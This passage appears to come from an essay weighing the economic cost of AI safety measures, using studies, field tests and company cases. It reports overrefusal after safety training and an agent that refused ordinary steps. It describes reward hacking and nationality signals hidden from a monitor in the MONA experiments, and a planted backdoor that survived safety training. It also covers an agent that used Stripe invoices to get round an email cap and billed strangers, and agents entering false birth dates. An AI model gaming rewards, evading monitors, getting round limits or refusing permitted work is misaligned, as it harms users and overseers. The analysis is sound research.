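The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model that averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science but gave harmful answers to 60% of dangerous questions. They trained it on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. When the examples were flat refusals preceded by a short, fixed thought, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the test average fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it was trained to reason. When the examples included long reasoning before the refusal, the model averaged 56.3% but still gave harmful answers to 31% of the dangerous questions.

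The training itself took ten to fifteen minutes on eight processors, so almost the whole tax was lost ability.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from the wording of the examples, which other models or people had written. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rephrased versions. When the examples were flat refusals, this recovered about three quarters of the lost ability and lowered safety by three points. With another set of examples it recovered only a fifth, so wording explains only part of the loss.

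Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further by changing the training method. Each training step nudges the model's parameters in some direction. Let g_s be the nudge that most improves safety and g_r the one that most improves reasoning. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of g_s that would undo reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

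If they don't conflict, the second term is zero and the safety nudge doesn't change. For small enough steps, safety training then doesn't harm reasoning.

| Model and safety training | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32B, flat refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, 32B, reasoned refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B, flat refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
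| Xie and colleagues, 7B, refusals in its own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14B | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 671B (one test of knowledge) | 86.6 | 85.3 |

The tests differ between studies, so only the change within each row is informative. The 14B model's gain is smaller than the effect of one extra correct answer on its hardest mathematics test, which has 30 questions, so "no measurable loss" is a fair description. Ordinary reinforcement learning on safety lowered the same model's score by only about one point, so the new formula accounts for only part of the difference from the 2025 result. Most of that difference probably comes from rewarding safe answers instead of having the model copy refusals.

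These tests contain no prompts that look dangerous, so they can't detect a model that refuses too much. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the 7B model in Sun and colleagues' experiments refused 4.7% of the time before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. Matching safety scores suggest that the reasoning results published for this model came from the version that refused 47.7% of these prompts.

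### Costs that ability tests miss

A thin answer is harder to notice than a refusal because the user doesn't know what the model left out. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies whose internal refusal mechanism they had disabled. The prompts were harmless but looked sensitive, such as a baker's question about how to kill yeast. Another model judged which answer was more helpful.

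On the hardest set of prompts, refusals explained most of the lost usefulness. On the other two sets, the restricted models refused barely more often than their copies, but their answers still lost comparisons, mainly because they were less practical and covered less. The loss was usually larger outside English. In several languages, users got less protection and less useful answers.

How much this matters to an owner depends on how often her work looks dangerous. If one in a hundred of the bakery's requests looks dangerous and the model wrongly refuses 22% of those, it refuses about one request in 450. But nearly all of a security company's legitimate work resembles an attack. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, found that less restricted versions of two Gemma models completed authorized security tasks much more often than the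 standard versions. Such customers have reason to want fewer limits, but permission for verified users would serve them as well as removing the limits for everyone.

The evidence on agents is mixed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares many training set-ups and finds that those which gained safety tended to lose helpfulness, with a linear fit explaining 77% of the variation. Even training for both at once did not produce behaviour that was both very safe and very helpful. However, the study covers only one benchmark and one training method, and it does not establish whether the method caused this result.

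*AgentBoundary* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is fixed. It tests agents on 2,787 groups of closely matched tasks, checking whether they finish authorized work and also stop hidden harm. No agent did both consistently well. With an add-on that corrects their reasoning before they act, agents completed more authorized work in all ten set-ups and blocked at least as much harm as before in eight. If agents often misjudge which actions are harmful, better judgment can improve both safety and usefulness, and a choice between them becomes unavoidable only when judgment can't improve further.

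Developers can also start earlier, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its synthetic training data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

### Whether the cost grows with the model

A tax that is small today could still become large. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures how much training it takes to bring a given fault below a fixed level in models of different sizes. If N is the size of the model, the effort follows

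$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where a and α depend on the fault and the method of correction. When α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, so safety takes a shrinking share of the budget. When α is above 1, the share keeps rising.

Canale tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, α was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about 11% less correction. For risky attitudes that the models expressed about themselves, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed three times as much correction. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, α was 0.83 to 0.89, but the result was too uncertain to classify. For the two faults with clear results, effort grew faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones, so extending the curves to bigger systems is risky.

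The most worrying result concerns a hidden trigger that Canale planted to make a model misbehave. A trainer who knew the trigger could remove it with 128 to 256 examples, but when the trainer didn't know it, ordinary safety training left it in place at four of five sizes. An owner may easily fix the faults she knows about and remain exposed to one she has never seen. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

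### MONA: a short horizon with a long view

Refusal training limits what a model will help with. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a limit on how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan. They designed the method to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designer would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one.

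Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward r^I and an overseer's approval r^A:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

After the agent takes an action, the overseer estimates how useful it will be later, without seeing its results. Training then adjusts that action using only those two terms, and the process repeats at the next step. The agent can still learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

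Suppose the bakery trains a system first to write quality standards for flour and then to buy flour that meets them. The manager scores strict standards at 0.8 and lax ones at 0.6. Strict standards are harder to meet, so the reward for the buying step is only 0.5 after them, compared with 1.0 after lax ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so lax standards total 1.6 and strict ones 1.3. MONA trains the first step without the later reward, so strict standards score higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.6.

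The first real experiment had almost the same structure. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and was rewarded when the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. The restricted version, trained with MONA, earned less reward during training. But its programs did much better on a separate set of thorough tests, so it would have been more useful to an owner who wanted working software.

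In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone without a monitor catching it. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model didn't do this and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

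Here the limit did lower measured performance, by up to 30 percentage points compared with cheating that worked perfectly. If the data described real borrowers, a lender would make more money with the cheating model until a court discovered the cheating. MONA would therefore lower the owner's return in the loan test, where the hack cheated applicants. It raised the owner's return in the programming test, where the hack cheated the owner.

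The third test was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data for a version using a neural network and found that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

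MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that contains the expected answers. An agent also still gains from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The overseer has to judge actions by predicting their results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the cheating returned. That rules out the cheapest way to automate approval, so the owner has to pay for people or models that can recognize a good step in advance.

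Heath replaced the perfect overseer on the grid with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version, the agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about how much imperfect overseers reduce performance, because that agent trained for about 1,500 steps and the original for about a million.

MONA should sacrifice more performance as systems become more capable. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly with a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and MONA would probably never have taught it that move, because no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems whose tricks people can't detect, and don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think monitoring is enough. Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task.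 On the grid, a somewhat longer horizon made up for an overseer's poor judgment, until it became long enough for the agent to discover the camera trick.

Some researchers restrict an agent's goals by training it to be neutral about how long it runs, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) shows how this can reduce performance, using a game in which an agent can extend its play from two moves to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent usually extends the game. A neutral agent picks a length at random, however many coins the extra moves would bring, so there is no upper limit on the number of coins it could lose. But if it chooses the longer game half the time, it gives up less than half of the possible coins. The loss also arises only in work where the agent has to keep itself running. A bakery that wants its purchasing system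 to work for another year, for example, can renew the licence itself rather than rely on the system to do it.

### People and AI on the same task

Keeping a person in the loop adds a salary and may also lower the quality of the work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

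| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text or images | +0.19 |

People did better with AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. It did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. The gain on creative tasks is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it clearly differs from the loss on decisions. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

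One experiment in the collection shows why relative skill matters so much. It used the same design for several tasks, and the AI was equally accurate in two of them.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

The last column gives the calculated score of a team that always knew which member to believe, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. The bird team came close to that score, but the review team scored below the AI alone, even though the people had useful information to add. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves. For example, if people overruled the AI on a fifth of the reviews and were right in only 40% of those cases, they would lower its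 accuracy by the four points observed.

### Whether the human contribution shrinks

On average accuracy, it almost has to. If the AI is right a fraction a of the time and the person a fraction h, and their mistakes are independent, the most she can add is

$$(1-a)\,h$$

A person who is right 55% of the time could add up to 15 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 73% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she could add only about half a point, and she would lose more than that by overruling 1% of its correct answers. Some of the potential gain remains if she is much better than the AI on particular cases, but it can never exceed the AI's error rate.

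The figures from Vaccaro and colleagues fit this, though they compare different tasks at one period rather than following one task as the AI improves. Gwern's chess example does follow one task over time, and there human partners at first improved the AI's play and later made it worse. But chess is unusually unfavorable to the human, because the rules settle what counts as winning. A bakery's manager, by contrast, may know that the chain is about to close two shops. Experiments that fix the correct answer in advance leave out a person's knowledge of what she wants, which is much of the reason steering is valuable.

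The experiments also mostly test one kind of oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. The slowest-step argument applies most strongly to this arrangement, which also gives the person the most chances to make a good answer worse. A manager who lets the system work and steps in only to stop or redirect it makes far fewer decisions. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI beforehand. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

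### Catching a costly error

A reviewer who is bad at improving the average answer can still be worth her salary if she prevents a disaster. Suppose a purchasing system places 10,000 orders and gets 100 wrong, with 99 of the mistakes costing $100 each and one costing $1 million. A reviewer catches the $1 million mistake but none of the others, and she spoils 50 good orders at $100 each.

| | Without review | With review |
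|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Cost of mistakes | $1,009,900 | $14,900 |

An experiment that scored accuracy would conclude that she made the system worse. Her salary would have to exceed $995,000 before the owner agreed.

Most experiments are also too small to be likely to include a rare, expensive mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies measured accuracy on as many as 500 different images and others on as few as 15. If one case in 10,000 is disastrous, a set of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one, and a set of 15 has about a 0.15% chance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people often lower the average quality of an AI system's decisions, but very little evidence about whether they would stop a rare decision that would bankrupt the firm.

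An owner should not assume that they would. The people who misjudged hotel reviews were looking at a fresh case and had nothing else to do. A reviewer who approves thousands of sound orders in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully, and those runs get longer as the system improves. If one order in 10,000 is disastrous, a manager who reviews 1,000 orders a month would see a disastrous one about every ten months. If the rate is one in 100,000, she would go more than eight years between them, and her employer would have almost no past cases from which to judge whether she was likely to catch the next one.

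## What deployed systems show about autonomy and returns

Programmers who use AI agents already have a job like that manager's, because the agent keeps asking them to approve actions that are nearly always sensible. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. This could mean that the agent is usually right or that people have stopped reading what they approve. We can better judge which by looking at how users' behaviour changes with experience.

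### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Claude models that other companies build into their own products. Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run fully automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

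People seem to switch from approving each step to watching for trouble. Where they do, the slowest-step argument is much weaker.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents.

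In other companies' products, about 80% of the agents' actions came from systems with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions. Only 0.8% looked impossible to undo, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

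A person took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. This fits plex's prediction that people will give up control as systems take on bigger jobs, although the reason may instead be that experienced users bring harder tasks. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where running the code is an easy way to find many mistakes. Owners may be slower to give up control in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

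### Preference or unreliability

Large developers also keep people involved. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers then review it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

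People might stay involved because they want control or because the systems still make too many mistakes. If mistakes are the only reason, human involvement should fall towards zero as the systems improve. It should level off above zero if people value control for itself or know things the system doesn't. Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code give a rough idea of how much involvement would remain.

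| Reason for interrupting | Share | Would a faultless agent still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | No |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Yes |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | Yes |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Yes |

At least 19% of interruptions would probably continue however much the agent improved, and at least 17% would disappear. The largest group is ambiguous because it includes both correcting mistakes and supplying facts that only the user knows. Claude Code's own pauses are consistent with the off-switch game. Its most common reason for stopping (35% of pauses) was to offer a choice between approaches, which is useful when the user knows something about her aims that the agent doesn't. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask,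 so these pauses partly reflect a design decision.

Other evidence favours unreliability as the reason people supervise these systems. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. None of the models that Hong tested in November 2026 met Epoch's standard for an employee, so even a manager who doesn't value control for its own sake has reason to check their work.

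*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, has said people will keep oversight even as AI helps to build its successors. That preference is easy to state while the systems still need help. The figures so far are consistent with much of today's oversight existing because the systems are unreliable, and a smaller part remaining even if they became reliable. They can't show how much owners would pay to keep that smaller part.

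Keeping people involved has not prevented large gains. The Decoder reports that AI agents and developers together completed a complex code migration six times faster than Google could a year earlier. If the developers did their share of the work at the same speed as before, that share took at most a sixth of the original time.

### Project Vend

An agent that saves a programmer time doesn't necessarily make money when it runs a business. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this in 2025 by putting a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first it lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be human.

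Results improved in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Several changes came with this improvement:

- Newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, so it was less likely to sell at a loss.
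- It could compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering.
- Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of any new product before quoting them.

Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. Prices and wait times increased but became more realistic. The requirement limited how the agent worked and probably raised its owner's return, as a checklist can for a human employee. The experiment doesn't show how much the requirement contributed, because the models and tools also changed and customers had begun to tire of haggling.

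A second agent was less useful as a supervisor. Anthropic installed a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved roughly eight requests for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business still gave away revenue. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so an owner who replaces an expensive human reviewer with a copy of the system may get little protection.

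People kept a good deal of control throughout. Claudius had no way to pay for anything, so a person had to approve each purchase. Staff also stopped it, with one message each time, from signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, and from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. A trait that users value in an assistant lowered the shop's profit, so the alignment tax was positive. Better instructions reduced the problem and cost almost nothing.

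### Shops and start-ups since

Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses. By August 2025 it had seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that this was not profit. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

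Luna, the AI agent running the shop, forecast a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that the shop had taken in only $2,000 early on. One founder, Axel Backlund, suggested that Luna could do each task separately but lacked some strategic ability. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a September visit that found no customers and a shop losing money fast.

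Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona, received favorable publicity in May from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In the same week, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported sales of $5,700 since mid-April against more than $16,000 spent from a budget of $21,000. Some of the money went to setup, but Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thought the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them Mona's token costs alone matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

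These are single shops with no similar human-run shops nearby for comparison, and new cafés often lose money. They also aren't fully autonomous. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

A larger test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, came at the end of November 2026. It has models invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all 15 businesses lost money. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

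| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Neon acted most independently, twice entering invented birth dates on forms, and came last. Fable refused to enter a false birth date and still made nearly all the sales. With five short-lived businesses per model, the ranking is weak evidence about which temperament earns more, but it does not support the idea that the least restrained agent earns the most.

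Fable was also closer to breaking even than its loss suggests. Its revenue and losses add up to about $1,710 in spending, so it recovered 41 cents of each dollar. It turned 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, while a business run by people typically manages about 4%. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in roughly $1,640 if the average order stayed the same. These figures leave out the cost of running the models.

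The start-up Bottleneck Labs ran a similar test with hardly any rules. Seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account, 72 hours and the instruction to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 of their combined $2,100. They sent 2,797 emails, and one agent, running Qwen 3.8, billed strangers $12,350 for work nobody had ordered.

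That agent had hit a cap on outgoing email. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices itself, and decided that this was "a legitimate workaround for delivery". An owner who relies on outside limits therefore has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. A bakery whose bank refuses payments above $5,000 could still end up owing more if its agent could sign a credit agreement.

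Such conduct might still earn money. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents responsible and voided the invoices when complaints came in, so nobody knows how many strangers would have paid. The models also differed from those in Andon Labs' test. Both tests show that frontier models in 2026 couldn't reliably make a profit in three days, with or without rules of conduct, and that they had more trouble finding customers than obeying the rules. GPT-6 Astra averages about $15,500 in the simulated year of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, but the models' success in simulation has not carried over to these tests.

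### Pricing software at petrol stations

The best field evidence that an autonomous system can raise its owner's profit comes from a much narrower product, software that sets fuel prices, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations have to report every price change to a public database, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used that data to study what happened to margins.

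Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things shifted at about the same time: how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, they predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand, since a head office's decision depends less on conditions at one site.

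Margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but stations with no competitor nearby saw no increase. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by about 28% if both did, starting about a year later.

This pattern makes it unlikely that the software simply predicted demand better, because a station without rivals would have gained from that too. The pattern also fits the laboratory experiments in which pricing programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. But the study infers adoption from behaviour and had no access to the programs' code, so it can't establish exactly what they learned.

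For a station that sells 3 million litres a year at a margin of 8 cents per litre, a 28% rise in margin is worth about €67,000 a year to the owner. Drivers pay all of it, so the social return is zero or slightly negative despite the large private return.

The study is often cited as a warning about autonomous optimizers, and it supports one part of plex's case. A system that acts without waiting for approval made money that a slow human price-setter apparently did not. But the software is bounded, since it sets the price of only one product, it has no control of the station's bank account, and the owner can switch it off. Even with these tight limits, it raised profit and harmed drivers.

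### Shared software for setting rents

The link between competitors was more obvious in pricing software used by American landlords. One supplier, RealPage, recommended rents using private data, including data from a landlord's rivals. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found that landlords with such software adjusted rents to market conditions faster, cutting them in slumps and raising them in booms. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat.

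The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing, its software may not use rivals' private data to recommend rents unless the data are at least a year old. RealPage must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. In October 2025, New York became the first state to ban landlords from coordinating rents through such software.

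The settlement restricts the software but leaves it on the market. Landlords can still buy software that reacts quickly to demand, which is the source of the social gain, but they lose the part of the profit that came from seeing rivals' private figures. The rule would have to apply to all software sellers to work, because landlords would otherwise prefer a supplier that still pools data. Antitrust law is harder to apply to petrol stations whose programs learn separately, because American law generally requires an agreement, and two programs watching public prices do not amount to one.

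### Whether buyers pay for control

Sales figures offer some evidence of whether customers value steerable systems, but they also reflect everything else customers pay for. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, up from 12% two years earlier, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. Anthropic advertises its models as safe and steerable and was not the cheapest supplier, so the shift is at least consistent with a demand for control.

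Anthropic's market share may also reflect programmers' belief that Claude writes better code. Menlo, a large investor in Anthropic, put the company's share of spending on programming at 54%, well above its share overall. A buyer who pays extra for a model that follows instructions may be paying for performance, control or both, and InstructGPT showed that the same training can improve both. Market shares are therefore weak evidence on this question, whichever supplier is ahead.

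Purchasing rules are clearer about control but are weaker evidence of willingness to pay. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to have human oversight and a suitable fail-safe for AI with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that don't comply. This guarantees some demand for systems that people can stop, but purchases made under the rule don't show that agencies would have chosen such systems without it.

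Insurance could put a price on control. To cover the bakery's 2% annual risk of a $20 million loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $400,000 a year, which is more than the unbounded system's extra savings. But insurers have far too few claims to know the true risk.

Many insurers have responded by declining to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI more broadly. An exclusion leaves the system's owner to bear rare, very large losses, which gives the owner more reason to prevent them. But if the wording excludes all generative AI, the owner gets no discount for choosing a bounded system. Some specialists do distinguish between systems. The Artificial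 Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover to an audit of the agent's safeguards. If its premiums come to differ between audited and unaudited agents doing the same work, the difference will measure part of the economic value of control.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has made control a selling point before knowing what it costs. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) connects the draft with growing industry concern about keeping future AI under control. Microsoft asked for comments on the draft, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

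Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) explains that a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The second requirement is the most likely to reduce returns. An agent that stops at an email cap loses whatever the next hundred messages would have earned, and Astra was so cautious that its five businesses made no sales. But a cautious agent also avoids mistakes such as sending $12,350 of invoices to strangers. Whether the lost earnings outweigh the avoided mistakes will depend on how often rules block useful work and how often they block something the owner would regret.

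Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no sales or test scores to compare. Its financial risk is also limited because the code covers only in-house models, and Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers too. A customer who finds the in-house models too restrictive can switch without leaving Microsoft.

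## Case histories of losses, liability and restriction

Microsoft does not yet know what its limits will cost. Other companies have longer records, which include a serious accident, many lawsuits, a bankruptcy and a worldwide ban. The effect on the market in each case depends on who gained, who paid, and whether the costs or restrictions came early enough to change what was profitable.

### Waymo and Cruise

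In 2023, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors (GM), both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Both systems were bounded, since the cars carried passengers only within mapped areas and under state permits, and either company could take its whole fleet off the road. The comparison is therefore about how quickly and carefully to loosen limits, not whether to have them.

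Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and waited until 2020 to open a fully driverless service to the public, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. By October 2023 it was also carrying passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Houston and preparing to enter several more cities. GM hoped Cruise would bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025.

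On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a minor side collision. The taxi pulled over to clear the road, which is sensible after most collisions, but this dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. It found the cars unsafe for public use and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not telling officials about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had played the video without pointing out the dragging, and that the connection was poor in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal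 regulators.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in state and federal fines, and reportedly between $8 million and $12 million to the injured woman. Together, these payments equaled less than two days of the company's ordinary losses, which were about $2.7 billion in 2023. Losing permission to operate cost far more. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably not the only reason.

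Waymo has kept growing. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, Fortune, 2026) reports that the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and now operates in 15 American cities. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to put its California total for September at 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's reported collision rate for the third quarter, counting even the lightest contact, was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

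Waymo stopped using freeways as a precaution for more than two months and returned to them at the end of July. California data show that it gave about 440,000 fewer rides from June to August than it would have at April's peak rate of 330,400 a week. Even if the freeway pause caused the entire shortfall, it cost Waymo roughly $9 million in revenue, at an assumed $20 a ride.

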